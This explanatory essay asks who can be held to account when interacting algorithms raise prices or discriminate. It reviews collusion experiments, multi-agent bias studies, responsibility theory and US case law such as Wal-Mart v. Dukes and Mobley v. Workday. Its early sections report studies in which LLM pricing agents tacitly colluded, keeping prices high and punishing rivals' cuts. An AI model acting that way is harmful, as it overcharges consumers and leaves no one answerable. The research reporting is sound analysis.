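Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the classic simulations in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions, keeps a running score of how well each has worked in each situation, and increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Their programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. As Marty and Warin (2025) recount in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the programs learned to keep prices high, punish a rival's cut with a short price war, and then return to high prices. Sceptics replied that firms might never use such programs, because they need long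 and costly training and a rival could easily exploit them. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) still described the size of the threat from self-learning programs as disputed.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's team had used. Each unit costs 1 to make. Under the market's demand formula, two sellers who each set the most profitable price given the other's price would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. In every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they contained nothing about cooperating or retaliating and no hint that its rival was a computer.

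Over 300 rounds, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in their instructions. One version reminded the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, while another mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, and the first led to clearly higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

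The researchers then looked for the cause. The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and some of the notes warned against price wars. The researchers rewound their runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding price wars, and let it set its next price. It charged substantially more than it had with its own notes. This is stronger evidence of cause than any comparison of towns, but the method can't be used on real towns because their past can't be rerun.

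*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these high prices are easier to disrupt than the early experiments implied. In its experiments, two identical, patient agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. That figure fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one could see less of its rival's past prices. A language model facing an older Q-learning program charged 2% to 8% more than the competitive price. A difference in size between two language models hardly mattered, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one's lead. This may explain why Fish and colleagues found that their result held when the two firms used different agents.

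The number of sellers matters too. When three patient agents competed, they charged 36% above the competitive price, while four charged 11% above it and five only 3%. This weakens the driver's case, because the town has five stations. But the agents had a limited number of rounds in which to learn, and filling stations can change their prices several times a day for years.

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), human participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The experiment found only limited evidence that this option raised prices, because participants kept overriding the algorithm or undercutting it, and fewer of them used it over time. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that prices may even be lower than under full-information competition when algorithms also bid for advertisements and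 searching takes shoppers a lot of effort.

A claim that a particular interaction caused an outcome can fail even when the outcome is worse than its baseline. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, an October 2026 simulation of firms that sell access to AI models, tested whether stale information about rivals' prices and the frequency of price changes combine to affect customers after costs fall. The researchers fixed the test in advance, and in their main setting they found no combined effect that they could distinguish from zero. Customers did fare worse on average than under the competitive benchmark, but the researchers do not treat this as proof of collusion.

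### Landlords and batteries that share software

Many American landlords use software from RealPage that recommends rents. Estimates of its effect on rents differ partly because researchers choose different baselines. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that landlords with such software charged less in downturns and more in recoveries. Data from a downturn alone would therefore suggest that the software helps tenants. Their model of the market fits best if landlords with the same software act as though they were maximising their profits together. In the model, this adds an average of $25 a month to a flat's rent.

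The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also set aside the software's overall effect on rents and estimated only the cost of coordination. NLIHC, a housing charity, reports the result as $70 a month in buildings that use the software, in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Neither figure measures the difference between current rents and what they would be if nobody used such software, which is probably the comparison a tenant has in mind. The effect of coordination is also hard to separate from that of better information. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that when firms pool their data, prices can change even if every firm still competes.

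Not every test has found an effect, either. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reports that researchers who applied difference-in-differences to RealPage's 2017 purchase of a competing product found no market-wide rise in rents connected with the merger.

A study of Australian batteries tests for interaction more directly. Large batteries store electricity and sell it when it is scarce, and software from a few suppliers calculates their bids every five minutes. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, looked at power that batteries held back during the evening peak. Using the market's own rules, the study recalculated what would have happened if one battery had offered more. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the extra power would have earned its owner $100 but lowered the market price, costing other firms'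 batteries with the same software $130. The test asks whether holding back makes sense according to this sum:

change in own profit + λ × change in the profits of other firms' batteries on the same software

λ is the weight that a battery's bids place on those other firms' profits. If λ is 0, the sum is $100 and holding back was a mistake. If λ is 1, the sum is 100 − 130 = −$30 and holding back made sense. Eschenbaum's estimate of λ was close to 1, but only where one supplier's software ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. As a check, the study replaced the group of batteries that shared software with each of 500 matched groups that did not share software, and none of them explained the bids as well.

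The effect costs consumers about $5.5 million a year. An investigator who grouped batteries by owner would miss it, because the batteries formally belong to independent competitors. The test does not show whether the suppliers intended the effect.

### Bias that appears only in the group

Joint effects can also arise inside one organisation's system. Some firms are considering using groups of language models that discuss a case until they agree, for example on whether a customer is a credit risk. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a group can be biased in a way that its members are not. They assembled 20 groups of three models and gave them two standard datasets, one about people's incomes and one about bank customers in Germany. They measured bias in several ways, including the gap between a system's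 accuracy for men and for women.

In one group, the three models had gaps of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when each worked alone. When they discussed the cases, the gap rose to 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the discussion format. In a second group, the gap fell below that of every member. This is emergence in the engineers' sense that Darius and colleagues use, because nobody could have worked out the group's behaviour from its members' scores.

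Across all the groups, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. The median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% fall on the income data and an 8% fall on the German data, although the typical change on one other measure was a small rise. In a few cases, the accuracy gap more than doubled. The researchers acknowledge that two datasets are a narrow base. The first example is also less striking than it looks, because the income test covered only 488 people and a handful of them could account for a change of 0.02 in the gap. The wide spread across groups is better evidence than any single example, and it supports the researchers' conclusion that firms should test the whole system for bias as well as its parts.

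### Why explaining one model is weak evidence

When an AI system refuses someone a loan, they might ask for an explanation and look for a mistake in it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows that this usually gives weak grounds for reversing the refusal. The paper distinguishes four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
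|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the facts, since she would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given the kinds of information the bank uses | Errors in her data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | Explanations that clash with common sense about who should get a loan |
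| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimated probability is off for some similar applicant | Explanations that clash with common sense about what makes repayment likelier |

Suppose an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This is odd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about somebody like her. But nearly every model is wrong about somebody, and her own refusal may still be correct. Common explanation methods reach only the two weakest levels, even when the applicant's common sense is right.

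Evidence about her own case is better. She might show that the bank recorded the wrong income and that she would have got the loan with the correct one. Or the bank might train 100 models in equally defensible ways and find that 40 would approve her and 60 would refuse her. If she deserves the loan on the information the bank uses, 60 of the models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are. So a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

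Freiesleben and colleagues deal with one model's decision about one person. Explanations are weaker still when the effect comes from several models interacting, because there may be no mistake to find in any of them. Each station's program charges 1.75 because the other four do. All five explanations can be correct while the town pays 2.5 cents too much, because each relies on the rivals' prices, which also need explaining. A loan decision can be checked against whether the borrower repays, but no similar fact establishes the right price of petrol, so the driver can only compare the price with a baseline.

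Reading the programs' code may not help much either. Marty and Warin note that a program can learn to punish price cuts without being programmed to, so a regulator may have to run programs in simulated markets to see how they behave. The OECD adds that auditing methods work better on one firm's conduct than on coordination between firms, and that the most effective methods often need both the algorithm and its data. For the filling stations, an investigator could run all five programs together, replace one with a simple rule that undercuts the others, and see whether the price falls. The investigator would need compatible records and either the cooperation of all five firms or an order against them. Comparing towns is less conclusive, but where stations must publish their prices, as in Germany, anyone can do it without the firms' consent.

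## Finding someone who can be made to answer

Suppose the driver now has good evidence that the five programs together add 2.5 cents to a litre of petrol. The driver still needs an addressee, a person or body with both the power to change the price and a duty to answer a challenge to it. All five owners will say that nobody decided on the price. This may be true, but it also suits them to say it, so the driver should check it first.

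### Checking that nobody decided

A decision can be hard to see because somebody made it earlier or higher up than the point where people feel its effects. The owners may have picked their software because a salesman told them that margins would rise once their rivals had it too. Somebody also wrote each program's objective. An instruction to keep the margin above 11 cents nearly determines the price, while an instruction to earn more leaves it open. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, changing a few words in the instructions changed the prices that language models charged. Legislators chose the rules that let programs read rivals' prices and respond within minutes. An owner reading the monthly accounts or an official reading the research may also have noticed the price rise and done nothing.

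Some organisations make their decisions very hard to trace. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls the arrangements that do this accountability sinks. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), a sink hands decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on the book, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Later a guest arrives to find that the room isn't ready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The guest can't reach the executive, who never learns what the cut did. Davies thinks every sink needs a broken link of this kind, which stops complaints from the people affected changing how the system works.

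The same note retells Davies's account of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines. Nobody there seems to have decided to lie. Somebody had at some point said or implied that audience figures were all that mattered, so staff understood that they had to do almost anything to keep the audience, and the later choices followed from that. A challenger can fairly complain about the choice of objective, which is easier to find than a decision to lie, although the person who chose it can honestly say that they never intended the result.

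Delegation can hide a decision not to intervene. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) describe a dean who avoids making an unpopular choice by passing it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No member can settle the result alone, but the dean could have said yes or no at the start. Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible if at some point they could have guaranteed a different result, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. If a competition authority really has the power to stop a price rise but leaves it to the market, it is in much the same position.

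In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers build some sinks to protect themselves, while others come with making decisions on a very large scale. He uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show that a failure can be explained in many ways. One explanation is that Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, decided to disregard warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. Others are poor communication between the company and NASA, a policy change that let launches go ahead unless somebody could point to a specific danger, and a contest for funding that rewarded frequent launches. All of these can be true together, and an investigator's choice among them often depends on whom they want to find responsible.

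The choice of suspects has a similar effect. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of a person who promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets. The plant dies because that person failed to water it, but the Queen of England failed to water it too. We ignore her because we never thought of her as involved. An investigator who considers only the five owners has likewise already ruled out the software's suppliers and the legislature.

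### The pay cut that everyone opposed

If the driver looks in all these places and finds no hidden decision, it may still seem that somebody must be responsible, since only people's choices produced the price. Philip Pettit thinks this is wrong even for a small committee with clear rules. His *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) describes employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up some pay to buy protection against electrocution. They have two questions to settle first in his version and three in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), where everyone agrees that the pay cut should go ahead only if the answer to all three is yes.

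| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would the protection work? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the pay cut bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should the pay cut go ahead? | No | No | No | No |

If the employees vote directly on the pay cut, they reject it three to none. If they vote on each question separately and a chairperson derives the decision from their answers, each question passes two to one and the pay cut goes through, though all three employees oppose it. Pettit calls this choice between procedures the discursive dilemma. A direct vote leaves the group contradicting itself, as with the flood wall. Voting on the reasons avoids this but can produce a result that nobody wants. Pettit prefers voting on the reasons where possible, partly because it gives people reasons they can contest.

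An employee who can't afford the pay cut might ask who is to blame. A can point out that she denied there was a serious danger, B that he doubted the protection, and C that she thought the cut unbearable. According to Braham and van Hees's 2009 paper, Pettit later concluded that the group is responsible in such a case but none of its members is. He worried that people could otherwise organise themselves into groups, serve their own interests and escape all blame. Holding the group responsible works for a company, which can answer letters and pay damages. It doesn't help the driver much, because the five filling stations have no joint organisation.

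### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, give the problem a precise form. A responsibility void is a situation in which several people's actions together lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They count a person as responsible if three conditions hold:

1. The person could act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
2. What they did helped to cause the outcome.
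3. They had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to help cause it.

An action meets the second condition if it was a necessary part of some set of factors that was sufficient for the outcome, even if the person could not have changed the result. If five people push a car that three could move, each push counts as a cause, although the car would have moved without it.

Braham and van Hees's simplest example of a responsibility void involves two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely meeting places. One friend goes to each, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because the other choice would have been just as likely to lead to it. Little is at stake in this case, but Braham and van Hees also point to a sharecropping arrangement in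 India where a failure to coordinate helps to keep people poor.

Responsibility can go wrong through fragmentation as well as through voids. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Alice and Ben, both voting theorists, and Charlie, an economic statistician. The chairman breaks the tie in favor of Ben. Under the three conditions, the member who voted for Alice is responsible for hiring a voting theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a voting theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for everything about the result.

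Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Without a dictator, some combination of choices and beliefs will produce a void or fragmentation, though the theorem doesn't show that this happens often. They would accept fragmentation, because voids let culpable managers escape responsibility and leave nobody with a reason to prevent the next disaster. But fragmentation makes things harder for challengers. One owner might be responsible for starting the price rises and another for punishing the first cut, and the two could argue indefinitely about whose part mattered more.

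They also deny that the pay cut is a void. A wanted to stop it and could have answered no to all three questions. The second question would then have failed two to one, which would have blocked the pay cut. Because A didn't take this option, she shares responsibility for the result, as do B and C. Pettit's void appears only if it would be wrong for the employees to say something they don't believe. This answer is logically sound but rather harsh, because A is responsible only because she was honest.

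Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agree about cases like the pay cut but prove that other procedures can have voids even when people may vote untruthfully. In their example, three experts advising a government on a farm policy vote on whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a surplus of food, and whether society needs one. The government adopts the policy only if the majority's answer to the first question is no and its answers to the other two match. All three experts say that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus that society doesn't need, so the government rejects it.

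None of the experts had another set of answers that would have been at least as good for the policy in every case and better in some. Denying that there would be a surplus would help the policy if most of the others saw no need for one, but could get it rejected if they did see a need. Changing the answer about need carries the opposite risk. Since the experts also don't know how their colleagues will vote, Duijf and Van De Putte conclude that nobody is responsible for the rejection.

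The example proves that voids are possible on Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, but it is less troubling than it sounds, because each expert's own answers imply that the government should reject the policy. If the rejection was a mistake, all three experts got something wrong, and most people would expect them to explain it. Duijf and Van De Putte also prove that a void cannot occur when a yes to any given question always pushes the decision in the same direction, as it does with the pay cut. Their theorem covers committees, not markets, but a market in which lower prices at one station tend to pull down the others looks more like the pay cut than like this example. In such a market, an owner who wanted to avoid a price of 1.75 would at least know whether to raise or lower their own price.

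What the filling station owners knew matters more. Braham and van Hees allow that a void can exist when everybody justifiably but falsely believes that the actual outcome cannot happen. During the first year, the owners may have had good reason to think that their programs could not affect one another. Once they have read the German research, they no longer have that excuse, and each could go back to setting prices by hand. On this account, the void might then end.

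Naumov and Tao apply a stricter test to the dean, which is whether someone could have guaranteed a different result. They illustrate it with the rule for launching American Minuteman missiles, which requires the President to give an order and two officers to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any one of them could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and one officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

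Naumov and Tao prove that, when everybody can see what has happened so far, a procedure for a yes-or-no decision has no responsibility gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one person can settle the matter alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about procedures that never spread responsibility over several people. On the stricter test, none of the five owners is responsible for the price, because none could have guaranteed a lower one. So an owner who says that nobody is responsible may be relying on a definition that the driver has no reason to accept.

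### A theorem about loops of people and machines

*The Accountability Horizon*, by Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga, contains a more ambitious result about groups in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. In one example, a doctor sends updates to a diagnostic model, whose output goes to a second model that recommends treatments, and the recommendations go back to the doctor. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the group's members, and set four rules, or axioms, for dividing it.

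| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member's share is more than trivial |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

They then score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that acts outside those limits 80% of the time and whose beliefs are fully independent scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The loop's score is the lowest score among its AI agents.

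The proof has three steps. For some outcomes, only the members of the loop have any effect, so by the first axiom only they can have a share. Next, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy score, because everyone's forecast depends on agents whose behaviour they can't work out. The second axiom then limits each share to the same figure. With n members and an autonomy score of a, the shares therefore add up to at most

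n × (1 − a)

Completeness requires this total to be at least 1, so a can be no higher than 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for a loop of three. If the autonomy score is 0.8, each member can carry at most 0.2 of the responsibility and all three together at most 0.6, so at least 40% belongs to nobody. More auditing would not help, they argue, unless it also reduced the agents' autonomy. The limit doesn't apply when people review the machines' output but the machines don't react to them, because then there is no loop. It also doesn't apply to a loop made up only of machines, so it would cover the five pricing programs only if their loop included a person, such as an owner who keeps adjusting the settings.

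The second step of the proof doesn't work as it stands. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that what a member knows carries little information about the outcome, and infer that the member can't give the outcome a high probability. But information in this sense measures how much someone's knowledge changes a forecast, and a forecast can be confident even if that knowledge barely changes it. A person in the Atacama Desert who has never seen a weather map can predict a dry day tomorrow and will nearly always be right. Similarly, an owner who knows nothing about the other four programs can read the German study and expect margins to rise.

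An inequality in the paper's appendix allows for this. It limits a member's foresight to the outcome's base rate (how likely the outcome is anyway) plus an amount that depends on information. The base rate then drops out of the final result without a good reason. Suppose the outcome in the loop of three happens 90% of the time. All three members can foresee it with a probability of about 0.9 even if they know nothing about one another. Each could then take a third of the responsibility without breaking any of the axioms, although the autonomy score is still 0.8. If the members have no useful information, their shares must add up to less than full responsibility only when the outcome is less likely than 1 in n, where n is the number of members. A repaired theorem might therefore apply to rare crashes, but not to a price rise that published research has made predictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga's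 check on 3,000 randomly generated groups could not reveal the gap because it used the same formula.

For rare outcomes, the axioms give results that hardly anyone would accept, even when no machines are involved. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and does. Nobody else did anything wrong. Under the second axiom, the driver can bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility, and the other 99.9% is left over. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by citing legal work on proportional causation, under which liability depends on the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns a harm that has already happened. For the drunk driver it is close to 100%, however unlikely the accident was beforehand.

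Courts drop the second axiom whenever they apply strict liability, which makes people pay for certain harms without any proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger must usually compensate anyone it mauls, however strong the cage and however unlikely the escape. The keeper's conduct still has to be a cause, and the keeper can still bear the whole loss, so strict liability can satisfy the other three axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that relaxing an axiom can avoid the impossibility, for example by requiring that the group as a whole, rather than each individual, caused the outcome. Their theorem can reasonably support only a narrower conclusion than its name suggests. If people are answerable only in proportion to what they could foresee, some harms will have no one to answer fully for them.

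### Liability by share

The law has other ways to make someone pay for a harm when philosophers would struggle to say who is to blame. One reason to use them, which Braham and van Hees mention in their 2009 paper, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that separating responsibility from authorship can give people better incentives. Under joint and several liability, a claimant who suffers one indivisible harm from several defendants can collect all of the damages from any of them. The defendant who pays can then try to recover part of the money from the others. If there are three defendants, each is liable for 100% of the damages, so the shares add up to 300%. This breaks the completeness axiom but does no harm, because the claimant can collect only once. The claimant no longer has to work out how much of the harm each defendant caused, and if one defendant is bankrupt, the other two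 bear the loss.

Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers how this could apply to AI agents. Suppose one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, and their interaction causes harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it does not settle how the three companies should divide liability. Product liability law can hold the assembler of a product responsible for its parts, but here an agent chose the parts while the task was running. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could choose joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The presumption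 seems the most useful to a claimant, who would know from the start whom to sue. It would also give the coordinating firm a strong reason to find out what the other agents did.

Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard a claim on behalf of women who said they had developed tumours because their mothers took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with them. Some 200 companies had made DES, and decades later the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court removed that exception, so a company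 could have to pay a woman even if it proved that its pills had not harmed her.

The driver could borrow this way of dividing a bill, for instance by charging a station that sells 30% of the town's petrol for 30% of the loss. But *Sindell* does not justify charging the stations in the first place. The women accused all the companies of selling a dangerous drug, and only needed to know which one had harmed them. The driver already knows which five stations contributed to the loss, but has no wrongdoing to accuse them of.

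A German climate case comes closer to the driver's problem. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, feared that a growing glacial lake would flood his house. In 2015 he sued the energy company RWE, which had never operated in Peru. He asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, roughly €17,000, to match its estimated share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He relied on a rule of German property law that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property without proving fault.

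In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against the energy company RWE because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. But the court accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection in proportion to its emissions, even if its power stations were lawful and far away. It did not treat the number of other emitters as a reason to reject every such claim, so a claimant whose house was in greater danger might have won. Other courts do not have to follow this reasoning.

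Two months later, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. It said that a state can break international law by failing to take proper care to limit emissions, including those of private companies under its control. An injured state can hold each state in breach responsible separately, even though many others contributed. The court did not calculate any state's share, and claimants must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a breach and their loss. The opinion is not binding, and a state is responsible only if it did something wrong. But that wrong can be failing to regulate, so a government can't defend itself simply by saying that private companies produced the emissions.

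### An addressee who is not a culprit

Liability by share can compensate the driver without lowering the price of petrol. To get a lower price, the driver needs somebody who can change it. Davies, quoted in A Working Library, proposes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability: people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By this standard, the owner of a single program has little to answer for, since the other programs would match any cut and the price would probably climb back. An authority that could make all five programs react more slowly has much more to answer for, although it never set a price.

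Davies's law is too simple for cases like Lliuya's. RWE could not restore the glacier, but it could have paid for part of a flood defence. Being able to fix a problem also does not by itself create a duty to fix it. A supermarket chain might be able to end the high prices by opening a cheap filling station in the town, but it doesn't owe the drivers one. Legislation or a court has to impose the duty, whether on the owners, a supplier whose software they share, or an authority responsible for keeping prices within a limit.

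Whether it is fair to demand something from someone who did nothing wrong depends on the demand. Punishing a blameless owner would be unjust, and making one pay damages needs a good reason, such as the profit the owner made from the higher price. Asking an authority to investigate and explain what it will do is much less of a burden, and investigating is part of its job. The driver can therefore write to the authority without accusing anyone. The letter should set out the evidence for the 2.5 cents and name the power that the authority could use.

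## Taking many separate choices to court as one practice

If the authority ignores the driver's letter, the driver may want to go to court. Courts mostly judge one decision at a time, so someone who wants to challenge an outcome with many causes has to persuade a judge to treat many separate choices as one thing that somebody did. American judges have faced this problem in suits against government agencies and in suits about discrimination at work, where challengers have had more success.

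### Why US courts will not review a whole programme

Americans who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an "agency action". In the US Supreme Court case *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), a conservation group challenged the "land withdrawal review program" of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The Bureau was reviewing old restrictions on mining and other uses, tract by tract, and had made about 1,250 separate decisions. The group said the Bureau was breaking the law throughout the program, for example by failing to give public notice or properly study environmental effects.

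The Court answered that the programme was not an agency action, because "program" was only a name for the Bureau's continuing and constantly changing work. The group could challenge a particular decision that harmed one of its members, but it had to seek "wholesale improvement" from the department or Congress rather than from a judge. The Court admitted that this would frustrate an organisation that wanted to protect wildlife across the country.

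According to a footnote, if a single order had applied the same measure to all 1,250 decisions, a person it harmed could have challenged it, and winning would have changed that measure across the whole programme. A challenger therefore has to find a rule that the separate decisions share.

The driver complains that the authority has done nothing, and the US Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) is just as strict about inaction. Campaigners said that the Bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress had told it to keep fit for preservation as wilderness. The Court held unanimously that judges can make an agency act only if the law requires it to take a specific, separate action. The Bureau had a binding duty to protect the land, but it could choose how, and the Court did not want judges supervising its daily work. By contrast, Congress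 once gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules. A judge could have ordered the Commission to write them, but could not have told it what to put in them.

An American driver who sued an authority for neglecting petrol prices in general would therefore lose. If a statute required the authority to answer every complaint within 90 days, a court could order it to answer, but the authority might still reject the complaint.

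### Naming a practice

Discrimination law lets people challenge a pattern that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. The company was in North Carolina, where 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids a requirement like this, whatever the employer's motive, unless it relates to the job. Lawyers call this unequal effect on a protected group disparate impact. The Act protects people from discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin, and a separate statute protects workers aged 40 and over.

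A claimant must identify the specific practice that caused a gap between groups, as well as showing the gap with statistics. Suppose an employer looks at a CV, a test and an interview, and hires 20% of the men who apply and 10% of the women. A woman who sues must normally show which of the three steps put women at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries.

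Congress softened the rule in 1991. If a claimant can show that the elements of an employer's decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the process as one practice. This would help the woman if the interviewers had merged the CV, the test and the interview into a single impression and kept no notes. It should also help someone scored by a program that combines hundreds of details in a way nobody can disentangle.

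The exception applies to "a respondent's" process, so it lets a claimant treat one employer's steps as a single practice. A claimant would struggle to use it to combine the choices of fifty employers. Congress also added the exception to the Civil Rights Act but not to the age discrimination statute. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court concluded that the stricter 1989 rule still governs age claims.

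### Thousands of managers at Wal-Mart

A claim based on a large pattern can still fail in court if no single practice connects the decisions behind it. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), Betty Dukes and other employees sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Women held 70% of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores but only 33% of the management jobs. The company left most decisions about pay and promotion to local managers in some 3,400 stores.

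To sue together as a class, the women needed a common question whose answer would help settle all their claims. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that they had none. It wanted "some glue" to hold together the reasons for millions of decisions, but the only company-wide policy it found was to let managers use their own judgment, which it considered the opposite of a uniform practice. A sociologist testified that Wal-Mart's culture left it open to bias against women, but he could not say whether stereotypes had determined 0.5% of the decisions or 95%. Regional figures did not help much, because a few bad stores could have produced a gap across a region.

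Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that giving managers so much discretion was itself a policy, and that its effects on women were well known. Wal-Mart was like the dean who hands an unpopular choice to a committee. Her argument seems right about the company's responsibility, at least once Wal-Mart had seen the figures. It is less convincing about each woman's own claim, since some managers presumably treated women fairly.

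The majority did say that if an employer gave every applicant the same biased test, they could all sue together, because the test would be the common element. Software that screens job applications may be such a test, and many employers can use the same software.

### One screening system, many employers

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and that they rejected him every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the companies.

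When employers share a screening system, it can shut people out of work even if no employer intends that. This rarely happens when employers choose separately. Suppose ten employers each shortlist half of their applicants. If they choose independently and more or less at random, someone who applies to all ten has about one chance in 1,000 of missing every shortlist. If all ten use the same score, the chance is one in two.

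Mobley's first attempt failed because he had not named a practice. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that the court could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was complaining about. He tried again with more detail, and Judge Rita Lin let his disparate-impact claims go ahead in July 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She pointed to the number and timing of the rejections, some of which had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

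Judge Lin also had to decide whether a software company could be liable for hiring at other firms. She accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to it. Workday would not be liable if its software only carried out an employer's own instructions, as a spreadsheet does when a manager uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the oldest. Mobley alleges that the software does more, recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

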